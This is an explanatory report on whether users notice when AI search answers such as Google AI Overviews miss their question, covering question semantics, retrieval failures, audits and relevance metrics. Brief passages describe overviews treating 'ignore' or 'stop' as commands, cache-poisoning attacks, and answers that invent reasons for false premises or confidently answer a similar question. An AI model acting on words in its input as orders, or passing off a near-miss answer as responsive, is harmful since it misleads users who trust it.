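# Can users tell whether an AI-generated answer addresses their question?

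## Questions, answers and the systems that write them

A generated answer is text that an AI system writes in reply to a question, with or without sources from the web. For decades, search engines gave people ranked results, an ordered list of links with short excerpts, and readers chose which to open. Many searches now return both. Google places a generated summary, the AI Overview, on many of its results pages, usually above the links, and chatbots such as ChatGPT reply in prose from the start. Aral, Li and Zuo (2026), in *The Rise of AI Search*, describe the change as a shift from choosing among sources to reading a single answer.

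Someone reading a list of links can skip the irrelevant ones. With a generated answer, the system has already made that selection, and if it selected badly, the text may be fluent and true but about something else. A mismatch is a generated answer's failure to address the question the person asked. It differs from a misreading, in which the reader takes from a text something it does not say. Before asking whether people notice mismatches, we need an account of what it means for an answer to address a question. Philosophers and linguists have worked on that for at least fifty years.

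### From a need to a query

A traveller needs to reach Leeds by noon on Sunday for a family lunch. Their question is "Does the 9:10 to Leeds run on Sundays?", but the query they type into a search box may be only "9:10 leeds sunday". The question leaves out the lunch, and the query also drops the verb, so it no longer shows whether the traveller wants to know if the train runs, when it arrives or what it costs.

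Librarians knew long before web search that the question a person asks can differ from what they need. Taylor (1968), in *Question-Negotiation and Information Seeking in Libraries*, set out four levels of a question: the actual but unexpressed need, a rambling mental description of it, a formal statement, and the question as presented to the library's system. Taylor called the last the "compromised need" because the person has by then recast it to suit what the files can deliver. Inquirers "seldom ask at first for what they want", Taylor wrote. In one case, a request to check whether a certain place existed turned into a search for information on rat repellents. The evidence came from open-ended interviews with specialist librarians and included no counts, so it establishes that the gap exists but gives little indication of how common it is. The librarians dealt with the gap by asking people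 why they wanted to know, whereas an AI Overview appears as soon as the query is entered, without asking.

An answer can therefore match the query without addressing the question, or address the question without meeting the user's need. In this report, a mismatch means that the answer doesn't address the question.

### Five properties of an answer

An answer is responsive if it settles, or helps to settle, the question the person asked, whether or not it is true. It is correct if what it says is true. It is supported if the sources it cites back up its claims, complete if it settles every part of the question, and useful if it serves the need behind the question.

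Suppose the 9:10 runs only from Monday to Saturday, but other trains to Leeds run on Sundays. The traveller might get any of four replies.

"The journey takes 52 minutes" is true and could be cited accurately, but it doesn't help settle whether the train runs. *Questions*, a handbook chapter on the semantics of questions (Dekker, Aloni and Groenendijk, 2016), gives a more obvious example: "Marco came to the party yesterday", even if true, doesn't answer "Did Muriel visit Prague?" The journey time is easier to mistake for an answer because it is about the right train.

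"Yes" is false, but it is responsive because it is the kind of thing the traveller asked for. Most theorists accept that an answer can be false. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Questions* gives the example "Who was the President of the USA in 1978?" "Gerald Ford was the President of the USA in 1978" is an answer to that question, but not the correct one.

"Trains to Leeds run on Sundays" is true but answers a similar question, meaning one so close to the traveller's that its answer can be mistaken for the one they wanted. "Not during engineering work" is also true and helps a little, but it leaves open what happens on an ordinary Sunday.

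An answer can be supported by the page it cites and still be false, as when "yes, there is a 9:10 on Sundays" cites last year's timetable and the train no longer runs. A claim can also be true but unsupported. Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery (2026), in *Measuring Google AI Overviews*, split several thousand AI Overviews into 98,020 single claims and had a language model compare each with the pages the overview cited. They found 11.0% unsupported. Most of these were claims that no cited page addressed, such as a statement that Coachella tickets were available on the ticketing site AXS, which may well be true although the cited pages do not mention AXS. In 2.7% of all claims, a cited page contradicted the overview. For example, one overview said the Artemis II mission would orbit the Moon, while its sources described a flyby. The audit measured only whether claims were supported, so "The journey takes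 52 minutes" would pass if a cited page gave that time, even if the user had asked whether the 9:10 runs on Sundays.

An answer's usefulness depends on circumstances that the question may not mention. Dekker and colleagues borrow an example about Sandra Roelofs, the Dutch wife of a former Georgian president. In a classroom, that description properly answers "Do you know who Sandra Roelofs is?" At a party, where the asker wants to speak to her, it doesn't help, because the asker needs someone to point her out. Similarly, "no" would be a correct and complete answer for the traveller, but "no, the first Sunday train is at 9:40" would help them get to lunch.

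### What it takes to settle a question

The idea of "settling" a question has an exact form in semantics, the study of meaning. Charles Hamblin proposed in 1973 that a question sets up a choice among the propositions that count as answers to it. But as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, this gives no criterion for what counts as an answer. Jeroen Groenendijk and Martin Stokhof offered one in 1984. In their account, a question divides all the ways the world might be into cells, with two ways in the same cell whenever the full true answer would be the same in both. The cells form a partition, meaning that they do not overlap and together cover every possibility.

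The question "Does the 9:10 to Leeds run on Sundays?" divides the possibilities into those in which the train runs and those in which it does not, and a complete answer selects one of these groups. The false "yes" selects the wrong one. The journey time selects neither, because a 52-minute journey is compatible with both, and so is "Trains to Leeds run on Sundays". However, "No trains to Leeds run on Sundays" would settle the question, since the 9:10 is a train to Leeds. One answer to a similar question can therefore settle the original question even when the opposite answer would leave it open.

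*Information structure in discourse* (Roberts, 1996) treats a question as a set of alternatives, each of which may be true or false. A complete answer settles every alternative, and a partial answer settles at least one. If Mary could have invited Alice, Grace, both or neither, then "Who did Mary invite?" has two alternatives and four cells, one for each possible combination of guests. "Mary didn't invite Grace" is a partial answer because it rules out two cells but leaves open whether she invited Alice. In general, *n* independent alternatives give 2ⁿ cells.

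A plain yes-or-no question has one alternative and two cells, yes and no, so a reply that rules out one cell selects the other. Strictly, such a question has no merely partial answers. If the question is whether a train runs on Sundays, "Not during engineering work" counts as a partial answer only because "on Sundays" covers both ordinary Sundays and Sundays with engineering work. Treating these as two alternatives gives four cells, and the reply rules out the two in which the train runs during engineering work.

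The wording of a question does not always show how much the asker wants to know. In Groenendijk and Stokhof's theory, an answer must be exhaustive, which seems right for "Who called?" But for "Where can I buy an Italian newspaper?", an example Dekker and colleagues discuss, one nearby shop is enough, and the asker does not need a list of every shop in town. Questions also carry presuppositions, which must be true for the question to have a true answer. The traveller's question presupposes that there is a 9:10 to Leeds. Philosophers call the reply "There is no 9:10 to Leeds" a corrective answer because it denies this presupposition. Most of them do not count it as a direct answer, though a ticket clerk who gave it would have dealt with the question well. According to the encyclopedia, "answer" is a technical notion that can differ between theories. Some disagreements over whether a reply addressed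 a question will therefore come from different notions of an answer, with no error on either side.

According to Groenendijk and Stokhof's handbook chapter *Questions*, understanding a question means knowing under what conditions it is answered, just as understanding a statement means knowing under what conditions it is true. A user who understands a question can therefore, in principle, spot a plain mismatch by comparing the question with the answer, even without knowing the correct answer. For example, someone who asks whether the 9:10 train runs can see that a journey time does not settle the question, but would need a timetable to catch a false "yes".

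### Why a reply seems to be to the point

Listeners usually assume that a reply fits the question rather than comparing the two. Grice (1975) gave the classic explanation in *Logic and Conversation*. He argued that talk is normally cooperative and that speakers are expected to follow certain maxims, including the maxim of relation, "Be relevant". In the best-known example, a man beside a stranded car tells a passer-by that he is out of petrol, and the passer-by replies that there is a garage round the corner. The reply does not mention petrol, but the driver concludes that the garage is, or may be, open and has petrol to sell, because otherwise the remark would be irrelevant. Grice called this kind of implied meaning an implicature.

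Roberts defines relevance more strictly, requiring an assertion in a coherent conversation to choose among the alternatives raised by the current question. Grice's looser version better explains what happens when a reply falls short. A traveller who is told that the journey takes 52 minutes may reason that nobody would mention this if the train weren't running. "Trains to Leeds run on Sundays" suggests that the 9:10 is among them. "Not during engineering work" suggests that the train runs on all other Sundays, but through a different maxim, that speakers should give as much information as the exchange requires. All three replies are true but invite the same false belief.

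Grice observed that a speaker who "quietly and unostentatiously" violates a maxim is liable to mislead, whereas a blatant violation prompts the listener to look for a reason. Listeners are therefore more likely to notice a wildly irrelevant reply than one that narrowly misses the question.

Grice's account of conversation concerns people who share a purpose, and it is not obvious how it applies to a program that composes text. Grice also admitted that he found the notion of relevance exceedingly difficult. Still, unlike a list of links, a generated answer has the form of a reply, with full sentences directly under the question. Readers probably bring the habits of conversation to it, but experiments are needed to establish whether they do.

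### How a search system writes an answer

*How Generative AI Disrupts Search* (Grossman, Smith and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "generative search engine" for any AI system that retrieves sources in response to a query and then writes a summary of them.

Google decides whether to show an AI overview before generating one. Xu and colleagues report that, according to Google, an overview appears when generative AI adds something to the ordinary results and Google's systems have high confidence in its quality. Google does not publish the criteria.

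A system may then rewrite the query. It can add words, correct spelling or split one query into several searches, so that "9:10 leeds sunday" might become "Leeds train times Sunday" and "Sunday rail timetable Leeds". Next it retrieves matching pages and picks out passages from them. A language model, a program trained on large amounts of text to produce more text, uses those passages to write a few paragraphs. For AI Overviews, this is a version of Google's Gemini model, which works with the ordinary ranking system and Google's database of facts about people, places and things. Finally, the system attaches citations, which are links meant to let the reader trace each claim to a page. Xu and colleagues counted a median of eight citations per overview.

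Each stage works from a substitute for the user's question. Retrieval uses a rewritten query, and the model can summarize only the retrieved passages and what it learned in training. If the passages describe Sunday services to Leeds but none mentions the 9:10, the model will probably write a fluent paragraph about Sunday services in general.

The links further down the page don't show the reader what the summary drew on either. For each query, Grossman and colleagues pooled the pages cited in the AI Overview with the pages in Google's ranked results, and on average only 18% of the pool appeared in both. Xu and colleagues compared whole websites instead of single pages and found that nearly 30% of the sites cited in overviews were missing from the first page of results. People outside Google cannot see the rewritten queries, so they can't tell how much of this difference comes from the rewriting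 and how much from the way the system picks its sources. A few overviews cite no sources, including one in Grossman and colleagues' benchmark that answered a request for the letters of the English alphabet.

### How often people meet an AI Overview

Google reported in July 2025 that more than two billion people were seeing AI Overviews. Published rates of how often a search produces an overview range from under 10% to nearly 100%. Most of this variation comes from differences in what the researchers searched for.

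Two studies followed real users. Chapekis, Lieb and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages*, recorded the browsing of 900 US adults, whom the Pew Research Center team chose to be as representative as possible. Agarwal and Sen (2026), in *Google AI Overviews and Publisher Traffic*, recruited just over 1,000 Americans through the survey platform Prolific and logged their searches with a browser extension. Other teams sent queries to Google. Xu and colleagues took theirs from Google's lists of trending searches, Grossman and colleagues used several sets of queries, including 5,000 logged from real users, and Aral and colleagues ran the same queries in two successive years. *Auditing Source Exposure in Baidu and Google AI Search* (2026) used about 500 test queries in each of two languages.

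| Study | Period of the searches | Queries | Share with an AI Overview |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chapekis and colleagues | March 2025 | Everything the panel searched for | 18% |
| Aral and colleagues | 2025 | Fixed collection, US results | 67% |
| Grossman and colleagues | December 2025 | Logged real-user queries | 51.5% |
| Agarwal and Sen | January to February 2026 | Everything the participants searched for | 42% |
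| Xu and colleagues | March to April 2026 | All trending queries | 13.7% |
| Xu and colleagues | March to April 2026 | Trending queries phrased as questions | 64.7% |
| *Auditing Source Exposure in Baidu and Google AI Search* | 2026 | English test queries | 97.0% |

Time explains part of the gap between 18% and 42%. When Aral and colleagues repeated their 12,000 queries a year later, the US rate had risen from 42% to 67%. Because the queries were identical, the rise must have come from changes at Google. The two studies also differed in their users and in how they captured results pages. Agarwal and Sen included only people who browsed often on a desktop computer with Chrome, and they saw each results page live. The Pew team loaded the pages again on April 10 and 11, after the month of browsing was over. The two studies do not show how many of the 24 percentage points each difference accounts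 for.

The low figure of 13.7% is later than both, and it reflects the kinds of queries that trend. Just over half of the sample was about sport. About two fifths of the queries were two words long, and these brought up an overview only 3.4% of the time. Fewer than 8% of all the queries were questions, which brought up an overview 64.7% of the time, compared with 9.5% for everything else. At those rates, a sample that was half questions would have given about 37%. Grossman and colleagues found the same contrast within their own study, where trending queries produced an overview 8.1% of the time.

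A question word by itself explains only part of the sevenfold gap in how often trending queries produce an overview. Grossman and colleagues also ran 1,000 questions both as written and reduced to keywords, and the rate fell only from 86.2% to 76.5%. Much of the larger gap among trending queries must come from what people are looking for when they type a question, and from query length: 58.1% of trending queries with six or more words produced an overview.

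Between 40% and 50% of everyday searches probably now return a generated answer. The logged queries and the early 2026 panel both support this range, as do the newest commercial estimates, from July 2026. Search Engine Roundtable's *Almost Half Of Google Searches Have AI Overviews & Climbing* (2026) reports about 43% from the analytics firm Similarweb and 48% from its competitor Semrush. The chance is higher, at more than one in two, for the traveller who types out the whole question about the 9:10.

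## How a generated answer can miss the question

A search system that writes answers has to interpret the query, retrieve pages and compose a text from them, and a failure at any of these steps can make the answer miss the question. People outside the company that runs the system see only the query, the answer and the citations, so when an AI Overview misses the question, they have to infer which step failed.

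### Misinterpreting the query

The clearest failures came to light in May 2026, just after Google began rolling out a more AI-centred search page. Searching for "disregard", "stop" or "ignore" had brought up a dictionary definition, but now brought up an AI Overview that treated the word as an order. Engadget's *Google is currently struggling to define words like disregard, stop and ignore* (2026) reports that several staff members repeated the searches and got the same replies, though the definition appeared once in a private browsing window. Android Authority's *Google's AI Overviews are so confused* (2026) adds "remember" to the list. Google acknowledged that AI Overviews were "misinterpreting some action-related queries" and promised a fix. In June, a Reddit user who searched for "you mean a lot to me", expecting an explanation of the phrase, got the reply "the feeling is mutual". In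 *Google's AI Overviews are way too chatty and personal*, Mehta (2026) reports similar results from the same search.

Google did not explain the cause in its statement. Language models receive both instructions and source material as text, so a bare verb such as "ignore" can probably be processed as an instruction if nothing marks it as a search term. These replies do not answer any question, and a user who wanted a definition is very unlikely to mistake them for one.

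An answer to a similar question is harder to notice. Query rewriting can cause this by dropping a detail, as when "9:10 leeds sunday" becomes "Leeds train times Sunday" and loses the specific time. Reusing old answers can also cause it. To save time and money, some developers store earlier questions with their answers and return a stored answer when a new question looks close enough. They measure closeness with embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent the meaning of a text. Each list can be pictured as an arrow, and the usual measure is the cosine of the angle between two arrows, which is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles.

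*A Three-Layer Caching Architecture for Low-Latency LLM Web Search* (2026) describes a system that returns a stored answer whenever the cosine reaches 0.90. "Weather India" and "India weather forecast" score about 0.94, which the designers count as a success. But someone who wants a forecast is asking about the coming days, and the stored answer may give only today's weather. *Similarity Is Not Validity* (2026), a paper on attacks against such stores, explains that adding a condition to a question can change the answer it needs while barely changing its embedding. The "9:10" in the traveller's question is such a condition.

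The same Google search can produce different overviews seconds apart, according to The Decoder's *Google's AI Overviews are correct nine out of ten times, study finds*, so Google evidently doesn't replay stored answers every time. However, many systems also use embeddings to retrieve pages, and the same weakness can lead them to retrieve passages that answer a similar question.

### Retrieving the wrong material

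An answer can draw on pages about the right subject but the wrong year, place or group of people. Xu and colleagues found an overview that gave an end time of about 10:30 p.m. Eastern for the 2026 Oscars. One cited page gave that time for the 2025 ceremony, and another gave only a typical length of three and a half hours. Similarly, a parent who asks how much ibuprofen a four-year-old can take might get a dose from a page written for adults.

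Whether a reader can see the swap depends on the wording. If the overview had said "The 2025 ceremony ended around 10:30," a careful reader could have noticed the wrong year. It said 2026 instead, so the answer seemed to fit the question, although the evidence behind it was weak. Something similar may have happened with a test question about the river west of Goldsboro, North Carolina, which The Decoder cites from the New York Times. Google found the right tourism website but named the Neuse River instead of the Little River. It may have answered "Which river is near Goldsboro?", but a reader who sees only the name of a river can't tell.

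An AI answer can also confuse people who share a name. Suppose a homeowner asks whether a builder called John Marsh has ever gone bankrupt, and the system retrieves pages about two men of that name. The summary may attribute one man's bankruptcy to the other, even though every page is accurate. Forrester (2026) calls this entity conflation in *Accurate Facts Can Still Produce A False AI Answer* and notes that two German courts now treat AI answers as the platform's own speech.

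Sometimes nothing the system retrieves contains the answer, which makes the question unanswerable for that system even if the answer exists elsewhere. Łajewska and Balog (2024) pointed out in *Towards Reliable and Factual Response Generation* that a system that responds anyway will build its response from marginally relevant passages. They proposed a check between retrieval and writing that predicts whether the passages contain an answer. To test it, they formed every possible set of three passages from those available for each of 38 questions, which made 4,539 sets. In 504 of these, no passage contained an answer.

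Their best classifier was right 89.1% of the time, against at most 83.9% for GPT-3.5, a model behind ChatGPT at the time. Since 88.9% of the sets contained an answer, a program that always predicted "answerable" would have scored almost the same as the classifier. Today's models are far more capable than GPT-3.5, but the task is difficult because a relevant page may not contain the answer. A page listing Sunday trains to Leeds is highly relevant to the traveller's question even if it leaves out the 9:10.

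### Going wrong in the writing

A question can assume something false. If the 9:10 to Leeds never ran on Sundays and a user asks why it stopped running on Sundays, a model may supply a reason, such as a shortage of drivers, instead of correcting the user. Full Fact, a British fact-checking organisation, reports real cases in *Google Lens’s AI overviews shared misleading information about images* (2025), for which it ran image searches on screenshots from misleading videos. For at least ten clips, the overviews failed to recognise inauthentic content or made other false claims about what the images showed. Four of the overviews repeated the false claim circulating with the clip on social media.

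Researchers at the ADM+S Centre in Australia also found that AI Overviews sometimes reinforce conspiratorial ideas in the search terms. Retrieval may contribute to this, because pages that use the wording of a false claim often repeat the claim. Such an answer fits the question as worded, so users who compare the two will not see the problem unless they doubt their own question.

An answer can also cover only part of a question. *Overview of the TREC 2025 Retrieval Augmented Generation (RAG) Track* (Upadhyay, Thakur and colleagues, 2026) describes a contest for systems that retrieve documents and write answers from them. One request covers the impact of sport on society, including athletes' pay, inclusion, culture and business, and how equipment, training and mindset affect athletes and the popularity of different sports. The organisers divided it into nine parts. A summary of the dispute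 over paying college athletes would be on topic and could be entirely accurate, but it would cover only one or two of them. If the highest-ranked pages all deal with the same part, the answer probably will too, and its text may give no sign of what is missing.

### What the published failure rates measure

The large audits of AI Overviews counted unsupported claims, false answers or points lost on a marking scheme, but none counted how often the overviews failed to address the question.

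Xu and colleagues found 11.0% of claims unsupported. Most of these, 7.0% of all claims, have the label "omitted", which means that the cited pages lack the claim, not that the overview left something out. The 11.0% total is uncertain because the team did not collect text from social media and video sites. If those sites supported every doubtful claim in the overviews that cited them, the rate would drop to about 5.3%. The team counted the Oscars claim as loosely supported, so the total may not include answers based on the wrong year.

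In *Does the Citation Matter?*, Agnoli, Barna and colleagues (2026) put 3,611 health questions to Google in September 2026 and got an overview for 96.4% of them. They estimate that the cited pages support only 56.7% of the statements that carry a citation, much less than the 94.8% of health claims that Xu and colleagues found to be supported. Of all statements, 20.8% were factual claims with no citation.

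Much of this gap probably comes from differences in the questions. Xu and colleagues had only 74 health overviews, all from trending searches, whereas Agnoli and colleagues used questions with a median length of 31 words from a test set for medical chatbots. The studies also checked support differently. Xu and colleagues accepted support from any page the overview cited, while Agnoli and colleagues looked for it in the pages cited for the particular statement.

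Physicians had also written a marking scheme for each of these health questions. Agnoli and colleagues used GPT-4.1 to apply the schemes and found that the overviews earned 54.2% of the points for accuracy and 21.6% of those for completeness. These percentages are shares of points, not of answers. The completeness score comes closest to measuring one-sided answers, but the physicians also assigned points to warning signs and next steps that the user may not have asked about, so an overview could answer the question and still score badly for completeness. How well an overview's citations supported it was unrelated to its accuracy.

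The best-known accuracy figures come from an analysis that Oumi, an AI company, ran for the New York Times. Oumi used 4,326 searches based on SimpleQA, OpenAI's set of difficult factual questions with one agreed answer each. AI Overviews were correct 85% of the time in October 2025 and 91% in February 2026, after Google moved from Gemini 2 to Gemini 3. *Oumi’s Study Finds 50% of AI Overviews Untrustworthy* (Webb, 2026), the company's own account, reports that only 39% of the 1,609 Gemini 3 overviews Oumi could fully assess were both correct and supported in every claim. On the 158 questions with usable results from both rounds, accuracy rose from 89% to 94%, but the share of overviews that were both correct and fully supported fell from 52% to 38%.

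Google rejected the analysis. In *Why Google AI Overviews expose AI’s biggest problem*, a spokesperson told Ortiz that Oumi had used one AI to grade another, on an old benchmark that was "known for being full of errors" and unlike real searches. The last point has some merit, because OpenAI kept only questions that GPT-4o or GPT-3.5 had answered incorrectly. Webb replies that Gemini models' scores on Google's own corrected version of the test are within about three points of their SimpleQA scores. Oumi's staff also checked a small sample of the automatic judgements by hand and found few mistakes. The 91% figure is probably a fair estimate for hard factual questions and too low for easy ones.

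An overview that contains the correct answer to a question must also address that question, so mismatches on SimpleQA can make up no more than the 9% of overviews that Oumi marked incorrect. Some of those overviews addressed the question but gave a false answer, such as the one that said the Bob Marley Museum opened in 1987 instead of 1986.

### Why "no" is harder than "yes"

The traveller's question is harder than it looks because the right answer is "no". In *Evaluating Reliability Asymmetries in Chinese Factual Search and AI Answers*, Liu, Feng and colleagues (2026) tested nine systems, including the AI summaries on Baidu, Bing and Sogou, on 12,165 yes-or-no questions from real Chinese search logs. When the summaries gave a definite answer, it was right about 74% of the time, but this varied from more than 82% when the correct answer was "yes" to less than 60% when it was "no". The overall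 74% is less impressive than it sounds, since a program that always answered "yes" would have been right on 69% of the questions.

The gap was even wider for ranked results. Liu and colleagues simulated a user who reads down the list and accepts the first definite answer. This user was right on more than 88% of the "yes" questions but only 32% to 45% of the "no" questions, depending on the search engine. The researchers suggest two explanations, which they did not test. Web pages may confirm things more often than they deny them. A timetable, for example, lists only the trains that run. Language models may also tend to answer in line with a question's premise.

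The same study comes closest to measuring how often AI summaries fail to answer the question. The share of summaries that did not commit to "yes" or "no" ranged from 17.5% on Bing to 24.1% on Sogou. Some of these must have strayed from the question, but others may have reported honestly that the evidence was mixed. The figure also excludes an important kind of mismatch, a firm "yes" to a similar question, because that counts as a definite answer.

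*TweakLLM* (2025) provides a direct estimate for reused answers. In a simulation with pairs of similar Quora questions, about 10% of the stored answers returned at a cosine threshold of 0.70 would not have accurately addressed the new question. With a different matching model and a threshold of 0.97, the share fell to 3%, but the system found only about a fifth of the answers it could have reused. We can learn little from these figures about freshly written AI Overviews. Their mismatch rate is probably well under 9% on short factual questions and higher on long or many-sided ones, but that is an inference from studies that measured other things.

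### How machines score responsiveness

Developers can't have people read every answer, so they use programs to judge whether an answer addresses its question. Es, James and colleagues (2023), in *Ragas*, proposed a method that works backwards. A language model sees only the answer and writes questions that it would fit. If the answer addressed the original question, these new questions should resemble it. The program turns them all into embeddings and takes the average cosine:

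score = (1/*n*) × [cos(*q*, *q*₁) + … + cos(*q*, *q*ₙ)]

Here *q* is the original question and *q*₁ to *q*ₙ are the *n* questions that the model wrote. In Ragas' current documentation, *Response Relevancy*, *n* is three by default. In its example, a reply that gives the date in answer to "When was the first super bowl?" scores 0.92.

A toy version shows how the method treats a similar question. Real embeddings contain hundreds of numbers, none with a plain meaning. Suppose instead that five numbers record how strongly a question concerns trains to Leeds, whether something runs, Sundays, the 9:10 and journey length. "Does the 9:10 to Leeds run on Sundays?" might be (3, 2, 2, 1, 0). The 9:10 gets a small number because one added condition moves an embedding only a little. From the reply "Trains to Leeds run on Sundays", a model might write three questions:

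- "Do trains to Leeds run on Sundays?" (3, 2, 2, 0, 0), cosine 0.97
- "Can I get a train to Leeds on a Sunday?" (3, 1, 2, 0, 0), cosine 0.94
- "Which trains run on Sundays?" (2, 2, 2, 0, 0), cosine 0.95

To get the first cosine, multiply the two lists number by number and add the results, which gives 9 + 4 + 4 = 17. Then divide by the lengths of the two arrows, √18 and √17. The average of the three cosines is 0.96. Other replies to the traveller can go through the same steps:

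| Reply | Toy score |
|---|---|
| "No, the 9:10 doesn't run on Sundays" | 1.00 |
| "Yes, the 9:10 runs on Sundays" | 1.00 |
| "Trains to Leeds run on Sundays" | 0.96 |
| "The journey takes 52 minutes" | 0.22 |
| "I couldn't find Sunday times for the 9:10" | 0 |

The false "yes" gets the top score because the method, by design, does not check whether an answer is true. The journey time scores low, as it should. But the answer to a similar question loses only 0.04, which means little in practice, since even the direct answer about the Super Bowl lost 0.08. The zero in the last row comes from a separate rule. According to AutoRAG-Research's *Response Relevancy*, which copies the Ragas instructions, the score drops to 0 if the model flags every question it wrote as coming from a noncommittal answer. Tuning a system to raise this score would therefore reward it for answering a similar question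 over reporting that it had found nothing.

Es and colleagues tested the method on 50 questions about recent events. For each question, ChatGPT wrote one ordinary answer and one deliberately incomplete answer, and human annotators chose the more relevant one. The annotators' choice also received the higher score 78% of the time, compared with 50% expected from guessing. So the method can often detect incompleteness, but the test did not include answers to similar questions. *ARES* (2023) used judge models trained for the task instead of reconstructed questions, and was on average 14.4 percentage points more accurate on answer relevance across several datasets.

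The older method is still in use. The OECD's *Catalogue of Tools & Metrics for Trustworthy AI* lists it, and *ragR* (Rehman, Lu and colleagues, 2026) builds it into a package for the statistical language R. The package's four scores generally agreed with the judgements of two people, with larger discrepancies in how it ranked retrieved passages and identified unsupported statements.

### Scoring by nuggets

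In another approach, assessors list in advance the single facts, called "nuggets", that a good answer should contain. They then check which nuggets each answer includes. The approach dates from a 2003 question-answering contest at TREC, the Text Retrieval Conference run by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST).

In the contest that Upadhyay and colleagues describe, the organisers applied this to 105 long requests like the one about sport and limited each answer to 400 words. They drew nuggets from relevant documents and matched them to the parts of each request, so an answer that dealt with only one part would lose points for the rest. They classed each nugget as either vital or just worth having, and judged whether the answer supported it fully, partially or not at all. The strictest score counts only vital nuggets with full support. One team reports a score of 0.19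 on this measure in NIST's *Proceedings*, which means its answers fully covered about a fifth of the vital nuggets, though other teams may have done much better.

For the traveller's question, the one vital nugget is that the 9:10 doesn't run on Sundays. "Trains to Leeds run on Sundays" doesn't contain that nugget, so it scores 0, whereas it scores 0.96 under the toy version of the Ragas method. Nugget scoring therefore marks down an answer to a similar question. But the false "yes" also scores 0, so the score can't distinguish an answer that misses the question from one that is false. Someone also has to work out beforehand what the right answer contains.

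Language models can now do much of this work. *The Great Nugget Recall* (2025) compared fully automatic nugget scores with scores that relied on human assessors, using entries from the 2024 contest, and the two agreed strongly on how well each system did overall. Agreement on overall scores is easier to reach than agreement on single answers, because errors in both directions cancel out over many questions. In TREC Auto-Judge, a 2026 task with entries due in mid-October, participants predict the scores of whole systems to help find out where automatic judges go wrong. A user reading one AI Overview needs to judge that single answer and has no list of nuggets to check it against.

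## Whether people notice that a different question was answered

Users can spot a mismatch without outside knowledge, but they need a reason to compare the answer with the question. The most thorough experiments on whether people make this comparison are older than AI search and concern politicians who avoid questions.

### Dodged questions in a debate

In *The Artful Dodger*, Rogers and Norton (2011) showed people a staged political debate to test whether they noticed when a speaker answered the wrong question. In the first of four studies, 333 people watched a four-minute clip online. The moderator asked one speaker about education and got an answer about education, then asked a second speaker about either universal health care or illegal drug use. The second speaker gave the same answer about health care either way, so some viewers heard an answer to the question asked and others heard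 an answer to a similar one. Viewers then had to say whether the second speaker had been asked about education, health care, the drug problem or the War on Terror.

After the matching answer, 85% chose correctly. After the answer to a similar question, only 45% did, and 40% believed the moderator had asked about health care.

The result depended heavily on what viewers were watching for. Rogers and Norton told some viewers only to pay attention, some to notice how much they liked the speakers, and some to notice whether the speakers answered their questions. Among viewers who saw the dodge, 69% of those watching for dodges could identify the question, compared with 39% of those told only to pay attention and 25% of those judging how much they liked the speakers. The difference between 39% and 25% could be due to chance. The researchers concluded that people watching a debate judge the speaker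 by default, which leaves them little attention for whether the answer is relevant.

Study 2 tested how similar the two questions had to be for listeners to miss the switch. In a computer lab, 243 people heard an audio version, and for some of them the moderator asked about the War on Terror, which made the health care answer plainly irrelevant. Of those who heard the terrorism question, 70% could identify it, while 54% of those who heard the question about drugs could identify theirs. This fits Grice's remark that a quiet violation of a maxim misleads people more than a blatant one. Listeners also rated the speaker from 1 to 6 on trust, liking, honesty and ability. The average rating was 3.46 when the answer matched the question, 3.28 when the question was about drugs (not a reliable difference), and 2.75 when it was about terrorism.

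In Study 3, with 275 people, viewers preferred a fluent answer to a similar question over a halting answer to the right one. Some viewers saw the speaker answer the right question in the same words but with pauses, "um"s and "uh"s, and rated this speaker 2.78. A fluent speaker who dodged the question about drugs got 3.24.

Study 4 tested a practice that television networks sometimes use, keeping the text of the question on the screen while the speaker answers. Half of the 288 viewers saw the text, which raised the share who could identify the dodged question from 39% to 88%.

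| Study | Viewers' or listeners' situation | Identified the question after a matching answer | Identified it after an answer to a similar question |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | No set goal | 88% | 39% |
| 1 | Judging how much they liked the speakers | 78% | 25% |
| 1 | Watching for dodges | about 89% | 69% |
| 2 | Audio only | 82% | 54% |
| 3 | Video | 84% | 67% |
| 4 | Question not on screen | 85% | 39% |
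| 4 | Question on screen | 95% | 88% |

(The 89% follows from the overall figure of 85% and the sizes of the groups.)

In the four groups that had no special goal and no text on the screen, about half of the people who heard an answer to a similar question could identify the question that had actually been asked. The share varied a lot, even for the same video, which had 39% in Study 1 and 67% in Study 3. It was lower in the studies with older participants, whose average age ranged from 39 to 47, but four groups are too few to show that age was the reason.

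### Remembering the question and noticing the dodge

Rogers and Norton counted a dodge as detected if the listener chose the right question from the list. Strictly, this measures memory, and someone can remember a question without noticing that the speaker never answered it.

The researchers point out that guessing inflates the scores. With four options, 39% would be correct if only 19% remembered the question and everyone else guessed at random. But people who had forgotten the question mostly chose health care, so they guessed correctly less often than they would have at random. The share who remembered was probably between 19% and 39%. The scores after a matching answer also overstate memory, because someone who had forgotten the question could work it out from the answer.

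In Study 2, when the question had been about terrorism, listeners who remembered it rated the speaker much lower than those who did not (a correlation of −0.49). When the question had been about drugs, remembering it made almost no difference to the ratings (0.08). Some listeners in the drugs condition evidently remembered the question but either did not notice the dodge or did not mind it.

This matters most for the two encouraging results. The viewers who were watching for dodges also knew they would have to recall the questions later, so they had a reason to memorise them. In Study 4, the viewers with on-screen text could read the question throughout the answer. The 88% shows that they had taken it in, but they may not have compared it with what the speaker was saying.

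However, people can match an answer to its question when that is their task. Before Study 1, 48 other people read the health care answer on paper and chose the question it fitted best from the same four options, and 94% chose health care. Most of the viewers who missed the dodge could presumably have done this just as well, but their attention was on something else, and many had forgotten the question by the time they were asked about it.

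### The Moses illusion

People can also miss a mismatch when they have nothing to remember. Erickson and Mattson showed this in 1981 with questions such as "How many animals of each kind did Moses take on the ark?" Many people answer "two", although they know the ark was Noah's. Psychologists call this the Moses illusion. The usual explanation is that readers check words only roughly against what they know, and Moses is similar enough to Noah to pass. As in the debates, the mismatch has to be small to go unnoticed, and few people would be fooled if the question named Richard Nixon.

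The illusion applies here only by analogy, because it concerns people who answer a faulty question, whereas a searcher reads a possibly faulty answer. If readers check answers just as roughly, they should easily accept "Trains to Leeds run on Sundays", since it has the right city, day and means of transport. The missing "9:10" may be even harder to spot than a wrong name, because the answer contains no incorrect word.

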